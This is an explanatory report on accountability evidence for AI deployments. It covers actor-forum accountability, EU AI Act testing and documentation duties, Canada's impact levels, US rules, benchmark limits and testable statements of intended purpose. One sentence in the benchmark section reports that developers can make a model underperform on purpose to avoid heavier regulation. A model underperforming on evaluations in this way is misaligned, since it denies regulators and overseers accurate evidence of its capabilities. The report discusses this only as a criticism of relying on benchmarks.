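# Accountability evidence for AI deployments: fitness-for-purpose tests, risk benchmarks and review

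## What accountability evidence is and who asks for it

Accountability evidence is the tests, decisions, reviews and records with which an organisation justifies its use of an AI system. A hospital that lets software rank its waiting list, or a bank that lets software turn down loans, may have to explain that choice to a regulator, a judge or a person it disadvantaged. The evidence is whatever the organisation can then produce, such as trial results, the minute showing who approved the system and why, the lawyer's opinion and the logs. Most of it has to exist before anyone asks for it, because some of it, such as a pre-deployment test, can't be produced once the system is in use.

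In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call that official or organisation to account. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that technical work on AI often starts from the virtue and ends up treating accountability as a feature of the software, as in projects to build "Accountable AI". The mechanism is the useful sense here because only the people and organisations behind software can answer for it.

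### Actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard account of accountability as a mechanism. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

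Each part of the definition excludes something. A press release does not meet it, because the organisation was free not to issue one and answers to no particular forum. Publishing a system's source code does not meet it either, because transparency gives a forum material to work with but does not require anyone to examine it. Consulting residents before buying a system is participation, which Bovens treats separately because it comes before the conduct and involves no judgement of it.

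Scholars have argued over the last element, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough without it. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, but he chooses the softer word "consequences" because many ombudsmen get people redress without the power to punish anyone. The consequences need not follow, but it matters that they could, and that an organisation expecting hard questions later may change its plans now.

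Bovens wrote about European public institutions, and his account fits AI well but imperfectly, because the people an algorithm harms are often neither the actor nor the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party alongside the developer or operator and the regulator, with courts often arbitrating disputes about harm.

### The chain from provider to affected person

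Any deployment involves four roles. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The user operates the system or acts on its output, and the affected person is someone about whom or for whom the deployer uses that output. If a council buys a tool to summarise case notes for its child-protection social workers, the software company is the provider, the council is the deployer, the social workers are the users, and the children and their parents are the affected persons.

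The council is both an actor, answerable to the data-protection regulator, and a forum for the software company, which it can question under the contract. The social worker answers to a manager, who answers to a director.

The difficulty is that knowledge and control sit at different points in the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe who tends to know what. (They use "deployer" only for a firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, which differs from the usage above.) Developers know the limits and typical failures of their models but not what customers will do with them. The firms in the middle customise the models, often with less technical skill. The organisation at the end understands its own use best but may never hear about faults already found upstream. Some risks come only from the way components interact,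 so nobody knows about them until the system is running.

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what an actor can see along the supply chain its "accountability horizon", which may lie only one or two steps away. In recruitment, each party can therefore claim compliance while the assembled system discriminates, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation at the end of the chain, and have regulators also recognise what the other parties contributed, knew and controlled. Forwarding the provider's test report is therefore not enough for a deployer, which has to secure evidence from upstream by contract and then test the assembled system itself.

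The same problem exists inside a single organisation, where Bovens calls it the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole body to account, or its head, or every member, or each person in proportion to what that person did. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but outsiders struggle to work out who did what. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends using a matrix to name, before deployment, who owns validation, approval, daily operation, incident response and redress for the people affected.

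### What evidence adds to a promise

An organisation that says its AI tool summarises case notes accurately is making a promise. The promise becomes a justification that a forum can check when the organisation also reports which notes it tested, who scored the summaries, what result it had decided in advance to require, and what happened on the notes where the tool did badly. A sceptic can then repeat the scoring or object that the notes were unusually tidy.

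Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lays this out as a chain: information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability, regulation or lost business. If any link is missing the rest does little. (The report dates from the Biden administration, and Werner (2024), in *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications*, notes in a later update that US policy has since taken a different direction. The chain is still a good description of how evidence does its work.)

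Evidence comes in three kinds, and an organisation needs all of them.

- Evidence about the system consists of tests: how often the tool gets things right, how it fails, and for whom.
- Evidence about the organisation shows who holds which role, who decided to deploy, what that person knew at the time, and whether staff had training.
- Evidence of judgement is the reasoning of lawyers and ethical reviewers on whether the organisation may, and should, use the system at all.

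A test score cannot stand in for a decision, and neither can stand in for a legal opinion.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes, across these kinds of evidence, between records *about* a system and records *from* it. Records about a system, such as risk assessments and training manuals, largely set out what should happen, while records from it, such as logs, show what did happen. The council's manual may require social workers to check every summary against the original notes, while the logs show that they open the originals one time in ten. A forum that sees only the manual will wrongly conclude that every summary is checked. Chappidi and colleagues also say that any record should be relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate to the transparency required, and comprehensible to the forum. A complete technical log, for example,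 can be incomprehensible to a parent.

Accountability evidence for AI draws on practices that began elsewhere. Product safety contributed testing against set requirements before sale, and the European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, uses its terms "conformity assessment" and "CE marking". Banking contributed model validation. In 2011, US bank regulators told banks to have people independent of a model's builders challenge it. Algorithmic impact assessment contributed a written account of a system's expected effects on people before it goes live. Canada's federal government required these assessments for its own automated decisions in a 2019 directive.

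### Model, system, benchmark, fitness and risk

A model is the trained component of a system, which also includes the data, settings, interface and safeguards with which an organisation runs the model. The recitals of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, state that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that official and academic documents define "system" about twice as often as "model", and that the boundary between the two remains vague.

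The boundary between a model and the system built around it has already determined who is held responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of the companion app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the maker of the underlying model because parts they had added to the system had elicited the content. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT instead concerned how OpenAI had gathered personal data to train the model. The data-protection authority let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, which changed the system, but the model may well still have contained whatever personal data it had absorbed.

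A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare a system with others or with a standard. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) use the word more loosely in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, where the "system accountability benchmark" is a checklist of 56 audit criteria. Benchmarks are easy to rerun after every change, but many score a bare model rather than the deployed system. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes a summarising model trained mainly on US case law, which may miss the procedural structure of an Argentine civil filing. Only a benchmark that measures the deployed system would reveal this. A score also predicts little if the model saw the test items in training, or if the items look nothing like the work. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark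 Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". It was seeking comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026.

Fitness for purpose is the degree to which the system, as deployed, achieves its intended purpose under its real conditions of use. The intended purpose is a written statement of what the system is for, who will use it, on whom, and under what conditions. The AI Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 3*). A high score on a different task is therefore weak evidence of fitness. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face likewise warned against relying on performance benchmarks to establish fitness.

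In the European Commission's text of the Act, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk benchmark scores how often a system produces harmful outcomes, or how severe those outcomes are. Safeguards reduce risk but seldom remove it. A named person has to accept or refuse the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

### One tool, three ways to fail

An accurate tool can still be unfit for its purpose. For example, the provider of the council's case-note tool might report that 97 per cent (an invented figure) of the statements in its summaries match the notes. Social workers might still find the tool useless, because before a visit they need to know what has changed since the last one. If the tool gives them an accurate history of the family with last week's injury in the ninth paragraph, they will go back to reading the notes.

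The provider redesigns the tool to put recent changes first. In a new trial, social workers prepare in half the time and plan their visits as well as before, so the tool is now fit for its purpose. The trial also shows that one summary in 400 leaves out a child's report of violence at home. The council produces 20,000 summaries a year, so it should expect about 50 such omissions, any of which could leave a child in danger. The director of children's services, whose decision it is, refuses to accept that risk.

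So the provider adds a separate search that flags every possible report of violence and directs the social worker to the original note. Omissions fall below the rate in the summaries staff used to write by hand, and the director accepts those that remain. The council's lawyer then reads the contract and finds that the provider keeps the notes, including families' health records, and trains its next model on them without a lawful ground. Even a large trial of the summaries would not have revealed this. The tool is fit for purpose and safe enough, but the council may not use it on these terms.

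In practice, weak evidence that a tool is fit for purpose can also become a legal problem, because a court deciding whether an intrusion on privacy was proportionate will want to know whether the tool works. But a favorable legal opinion does not improve a tool that produces useless summaries.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

Bovens observes that public bodies face "the problem of many eyes", because they must account to several forums that each want different information and apply their own criteria. Organisations that deploy AI are in the same position.

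| Who asks | The question | What can follow from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Did the organisation meet its duties, and can it prove that it did? | Fines, orders to change or stop |
| Courts | Did this use of the system wrong this person, and who is liable? | Damages, a quashed decision |
| Buyers | Will it do our work, and are the provider's claims true? | No sale, or stricter contract terms |
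| Insurers | How often will it lead to a claim, and how large a one? | A higher premium, an exclusion, no cover |
| Inspectors and auditors | Does daily practice match the file? | Critical findings, often public |
| Affected persons and the wider public | What did it do to people like me, why, and who will put it right? | Complaints, lawsuits, political pressure |

These forums differ in strength. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed standards. Judges now have to decide how far standards written for human conduct apply to AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of holding providers and deployers to account for what their models and agents do. Auditors and ombudsmen can expose a failure but usually cannot compel a remedy, so they depend on a parliament or a minister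 to apply pressure.

Buyers can demand accountability evidence even where no law requires it, because they can refuse to sign a contract without it. Goodman recommended that the US government require sound AI assurance from its suppliers and grantees, expecting the practice to spread to the rest of the market. Insurers could create similar pressure through the price of cover, but this is still mostly a prospect. Gursoy and Kakadiaris mention algorithm insurance only as something that may in future depend on how well people can explain how a system works.

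The public is the weakest forum, because panels and published reports often give it no power to judge or sanction. In work with British police, Bayerl found in *AI Accountability in Policing and Security (AIPAS)* that the public is also made up of many audiences, who differ in what they need to know and whom they believe.

The same evidence can satisfy one of these forums and fail another. An insurer can use the council's figure of one omission in 400 to decide roughly what to charge. A parent whose child's report was among the missing ones will ask what happened to that summary, who read it, and whether that person had been told to check the original. The parent might find those answers in the log and the training record, but not in an average.

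## What laws and regulators require organisations to show

The European Union's AI Act sets out in detail what evidence organisations must hold about AI systems, mostly for those it classes as high-risk. Providers carry most of these duties, and deployers have a shorter list. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, largely because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. Elsewhere, Canada scales its duties to the impact of a decision, the main US framework is voluntary, and three US states have written rules for developers of the most powerful models.

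### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them filtering job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets benefits or credit, prioritising emergency calls and identifying people at a distance by their faces. AI also counts as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs outside assessment under EU product law. (The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as it now stands.)

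A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list should not be classed as high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks the applicants probably would not, since the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system, and give the reasoning to any authority that asks for it.

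### Testing against a threshold fixed in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how large they are under both normal use and predictable misuse. It must remove risks through design where it can, add controls for those it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the article does not specify who decides this. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes many of the risks that arise inside a deployer's organisation.

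Testing must take place before the system goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is what the tester measures, and a threshold is the result the system has to reach. The word "probabilistic" matters because a test covers only a sample of cases. Suppose a provider commits to showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that its recruitment tool wrongly rejects no more than 3 per cent of suitable applicants (invented figures). The provider needs a random sample of at least 99 suitable applicants if the tool wrongly rejects none of them. To allow for one wrongful rejection, it would have to plan beforehand for a sample of 157. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the provider from choosing one that the tool is already known to pass.

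Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be representative of the people the system will be used on and to reflect the place and setting of use. Under Article 42, a provider that trained and tested its system on data from that place and setting is legally presumed to have met the second requirement. A provider that tested a recruitment tool only on applicants in Germany would not get this presumption for use in Portugal.

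### The technical file and the declared accuracy

Before sale, the provider must also draw up technical documentation with at least the contents listed in Annex IV. The documentation describes the system's intended purpose, the design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the human oversight measures and the risk management process. The provider must explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system and give its accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use it. The file must also contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", and few of the Act's other provisions link results to named people in this way. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form, an option that the 2026 amendments extended to somewhat larger firms.

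The whole file is for the authorities and, in some cases, an outside assessor, so few others outside the provider will see it. The deployer receives the instructions for use, in which Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. A buyer can hold the provider to a declared figure and ask whether the metric is relevant to the buyer's own work.

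### Why the Act sets no accuracy figure

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no number. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's in-house science service, explains that even the more detailed technical standards may not give one, because high-risk systems are too varied for a single set of metrics and thresholds. The brief calls for standards that define how a provider chooses a metric and a threshold, and how it demonstrates that the choice was good.

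This approach is reasonable because the same accuracy percentage could be excellent for a tool that sorts exam scripts and disastrous for one that decides which emergency call gets the next ambulance. Even within one use, the harm from a false alarm differs from the harm from a miss. But the approach lets each provider define success for its own product, so two providers of similar tools can declare accuracy on metrics that can't be compared.

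*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's obligations into eleven requirements and attaches concrete checks to each. The checks are either controls, which examine procedures and documents, or tests, which examine the system's behaviour. For robustness and accuracy, the paper proposes stress tests, attacks by a red team (people who try to make the system fail) and a check on whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For human oversight, all seven checks are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. A system could pass that control even if operators never used the override. The Joint Research Centre expects standards to go further and define how to test whether oversight prevents harm, with real people taking part where necessary.

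### Who checks the provider

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. For most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit and benefits, the provider carries it out alone. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. A named person then signs a declaration of conformity, which the provider issues under its sole responsibility.

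The rules are stricter for providers of biometric systems, who may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing law on that product. A system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification that the original one did not cover.

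So the provider of a recruitment tool may pick the metric, set the threshold, run the test, judge the result and sign the declaration. National authorities can demand the file afterwards, and the Commission can require outside assessment for more of the Annex III uses. How much this constrains providers depends on how often the authorities ask for the file, and several member states have been slow to set up those authorities.

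### What the deployer has to show

Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must also monitor the system in operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and people have a right to know when an Annex III system is used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

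Article 26 does not require the deployer to test the system's accuracy on its own cases before using it. A council could comply with good instructions, a trained overseer and complete logs, and still not know whether the tool works in its own offices. Under the Act, the deployer receives the provider's accuracy figure and must monitor the system in use. Because some faults appear only in the assembled system, as Reed and colleagues explained, an organisation that does no further checks has done little more than meet the Act's minimum.

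A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that takes a general-purpose chatbot and has it rank job applicants would then have to produce the whole technical file. The original provider must help with documentation and access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

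### New dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which together would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date could justify.

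The regulation also clarified a grace period. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model into service before the relevant date, it can keep supplying identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could in principle stay exempt indefinitely, though few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

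Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, the high-risk rules were too demanding from the start, and the EU has only gained time. The legislators argue more narrowly that companies cannot comply efficiently with requirements that nobody has yet translated into technical terms. Both views can be true, but the extra time helps only if someone completes that translation.

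That translation is the job of harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption begins some time after the standards bodies publish the standard because, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews it against the Act and then submits its reference to the EU's Official Journal.

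The work has run late almost from the beginning. A presentation published by the Council of the EU lists an original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2026. In October 2025 the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, decided to save time by dropping the formal vote on a draft that had passed its public enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. When the vote is dropped, comments made during the enquiry are left for the standard's next version.

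One important standard, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* from Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. Quality management covers the written procedures by which a provider designs, tests, changes and keeps records of its systems. Such a standard can require a company to have a testing procedure, but it can't specify how accurate the company's recruitment tool must be. Many of the other standards are unfinished. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards, the AI committee has published 18 documents and has 35 still under development. The draft on cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

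A certificate under an existing international standard may not fill the gap. The Joint Research Centre warns that those standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people the AI affects. For example, a bank can manage the risk to its reputation well and still wrongly refuse people loans. If the European standards don't arrive, or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

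The legislators left "appropriate" undefined, so much of the decision about what it means falls to technical committees, whose discussions few outsiders follow. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on this point in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Faster drafting conflicts with wider scrutiny here, and so far the standards bodies have mostly been under pressure to go faster.

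### Where the law relies on benchmarks

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, identifies two other parts of the Act that rely on benchmarks. One covers regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies can develop and test systems. The other covers general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on. Benchmark results help determine whether such a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider.

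Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and grouped the complaints into nine kinds. Some concern how benchmarks are built, such as a failure to document where test items came from. One study they cite found that more than 70 per cent of the benchmark data sets in prominent computer vision papers came from another domain. Other complaints are that a benchmark may not measure what it is named after, that developers have commercial reasons to chase high scores, and that developers can deliberately make a model underperform, for example to avoid heavier regulation triggered by a high score. Safety benchmark scores can also track general capability so closely that a more capable model looks safer without being safer.

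The review shows that these faults exist and recur across fields. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers chose papers that were mainly about problems with benchmarks. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the systems being scored, and they don't conclude that regulators should stop using benchmarks.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo partly defends benchmarks, arguing that developers can use one to tell which of two models is better even when it is a poor test of whether either is good enough. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. A buyer could still have relied on the ranking to choose between models, although the scores were too unreliable for a regulator checking whether a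 model cleared 75 per cent. Koyejo adds that rankings can also become unreliable, for example when some developers train towards the test more than others do.

Regulators usually need the certificate. As Koyejo points out, a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot and decide afterwards, but a regulator often can't try a system first. Its tools either work after the event, like recalls and liability, or depend on public, standardised evidence submitted beforehand. Once a rule contains a number, companies start optimising for it, so an accuracy figure written into a statute might stop meaning much soon after it took effect. This gives lawmakers a second reason to leave such figures out, besides the variety of systems.

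The argument has limits. The AI Act allows providers to test under real-world conditions before sale, subject to safeguards, and the sandboxes let authorities observe. The UK's financial regulator also supervises live testing. These arrangements give regulators something like a pilot, but only for the few systems that enter them. The criticisms are also stronger for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to test against, than for high-risk systems. For high-risk systems, a benchmark is one possible method within a test that must fit the intended purpose, so a provider who relied on a generic score would have trouble justifying it in the technical file.

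### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires more evidence for automated decisions that are likely to have a greater impact. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. It applies to federal departments that use automation to make or support administrative decisions. Before launch, a department answers a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, from level I for decisions with minor, brief and easily reversed effects to level IV for decisions with very high and irreversible effects. Good safeguards can lower the score by a limited amount.

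The duties increase with the level. Every department must publish its assessment and test its data for unintended bias. From level II, it must also have outside or otherwise qualified experts review the system, and must publish at least a summary of their findings. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval before it can operate. A revision in June 2025 gave departments with older systems a year to comply.

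The Canadian scale distinguishes more finely than the EU's list between minor decisions, such as a parking permit, and serious ones, such as a deportation. It also puts the main burden on the deployer, who knows how the decision affects people. Its two weaknesses are that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and that the level determines how much review a system gets but not how well it has to perform. The directive applies only to the federal government, so a Canadian bank or employer has no obligations under it.

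### The United States

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and open to any organisation. It has four functions: "govern" (assign responsibility), "map" (set out the context and possible harms), "measure" (test) and "manage" (decide what to do about the results, including whether to deploy at all). The framework calls for tests under conditions similar to actual use, and for a record of where the results stop applying. It explicitly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Buscemi and colleagues find it too general, and too remote from the EU's legal duties, to serve as a checklist for the AI Act. It is more useful as a shared vocabulary, and a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

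Federal agencies have firmer rules for their own use of AI. A memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 of April 2025, replaced the Biden administration's version but kept much of its structure. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review within the agency. It must also monitor the system, train its operators, ensure that people can intervene and offer those affected a way to appeal. If a supplier won't give the agency access to its model, the agency must still test it, for example by sending queries and studying the answers.

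The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written justification, which the agency reports to the Office of Management and Budget and summarises publicly. Of these regimes, the memorandum is the clearest example of a law-like rule that makes the deployer, rather than the supplier, prove that a tool works in the deployer's own setting. But it is an executive policy, so the next administration can rewrite it as easily as the current one did.

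California and New York regulate the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

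Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further by requiring, from 2028, annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state law.

These laws help a deployer only indirectly. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a frontier model can learn from the developer's framework how the company looks for catastrophic misuse, but not whether the tool prioritises patients correctly. The developer also sets the thresholds in its framework, so a regulator or auditor can mainly establish whether the company did what it promised.

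### Who sets the pass mark

None of these regimes sets a general minimum level of accuracy for systems. They differ in who must choose the minimum and who can see that choice.

| Regime | Who produces evidence | Of what | When | Who sees it | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, tests, technical file, declared accuracy | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Authorities on request; a notified body in some cases; deployers see the instructions | The provider, who must show that it is appropriate |
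| EU AI Act, deployers | Organisation using a high-risk system | Oversight, monitoring, logs | During use, from the same dates | Authorities; the provider, if a risk appears | Nobody: the deployer follows the provider's instructions |
| Canada's directive | Federal department | Impact score, bias tests, expert review from level II | Before launch, since 2019 | The public; the Treasury Board at level IV | The Treasury Board sets the levels, the department the required performance |
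| NIST framework | Any organisation that opts in | Context, test results, decisions on risk | Throughout the system's life | Whoever the organisation shows, or a buyer under contract | The organisation |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Pre-deployment tests, impact assessment, monitoring | Before and during use; existing systems by April 2026 | The agency's AI officer; the budget office and public see waivers | The agency |
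| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework, incidents | Since January 2026; incidents within 15 days | The public and the state | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incidents | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | The public, the state and the auditor | The developer |

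## Stating the purpose and setting the pass mark

None of these regimes sets a pass mark, so the organisation has to choose one, and it can't do that sensibly until it has written down what the system is for. Under the AI Act, the provider states an intended purpose, but writes it for all its potential customers. A deployer needs a narrower statement that covers its own staff, its cases and the decision it plans to make with the output.

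### A purpose that someone could test

The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, advises makers of medical software that a statement of intended purpose is probably unsuitable if nobody could run a trial to show that the software performs as claimed (*Crafting an intended purpose*, 2023).

The guidance illustrates this with an imaginary tool that looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The maker's first draft describes a product for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" that alerts users when to refer patients. The table compares that draft with a version assembled from the MHRA's rewrite and its comments.

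| Element | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Monitor disease progression | Help identify stage 1 diabetic retinopathy |
| Users | "Users" | Optometrists trained on the software |
| Affected people | Patients with diabetes | Adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes |
| Inputs | Not stated | Images from one named make of scanner, on two named versions of its operating system |
| Operating conditions | Not stated | Optometry in the community, outside specialist hospitals |
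| Excluded uses | None | Type 1 diabetes; later stages of the disease |
| Decision the output feeds | When to refer for treatment | Whether the optometrist refers the patient to specialist care |
| Performance | None | At least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. The age limits exist because the maker trained the tool only on people of that age with type 2 diabetes, and never showed that it worked on anyone else. If the maker doesn't specify a population, the MHRA assumes the largest possible one and expects evidence for all of it.

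A precise statement of purpose can still claim more than the evidence supports. In another of the MHRA's illustrations, a tool is meant to help GPs spot gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70, but the test images came from specialists at a single centre of excellence and from patients aged 43 to 79. The maker has to run a study with GPs and narrow the age range to 45 to 75, which delays approval by two years.

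The same elements work outside medicine. "Helps social workers with case notes" is too vague to test. The council from the earlier example could instead write that the tool shows a qualified social worker, before a home visit, what has changed in a family's notes since the last visit. The statement would say that the tool works on typed notes from the council's own system and not on scanned letters. It would also say that the social worker uses the tool to plan the visit, and that nobody may use it to close a case or rank families by risk. A tester would then know whom to recruit, which notes to sample and what to count as a failure.

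Limits on a product's permitted uses are harder to enforce when it runs on a language model, because people can ask it for almost anything. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not represent MHRA policy, describes a February 2026 discussion of two such products. TORTUS turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, and it was hard to say when documentation becomes diagnosis. Numan sells a health coach as a wellness product but planned to have it explain customers' blood tests. The participants thought a disclaimer would not be enough and wanted technical limits on what the product will answer. A deployer can test such limits by having people try to get round them.

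### Whether the job needs AI at all

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and policymakers usually didn't ask whether a system works. They worried that AI would be biased, opaque or too powerful, and often assumed that it did its job. Audits of hiring software, for instance, checked whether selection rates for protected groups were close enough to those for others, but rarely whether the software's predictions were valid. From a database of incidents and controversies, Raji and colleagues drew 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. Cases collected this way illustrate how AI tools fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Raji and colleagues also point to New York's transport authority, which went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

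AI has become far more capable since then, and the later evidence is mostly about organisations that don't know how well their tools work. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 70 Dutch government organisations. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) puts the count at 42 of 120 and reports that most of the others did as well as expected or better. The organisations were reporting on their own systems, though, and it is easy to say that a system met expectations if nobody wrote them down.

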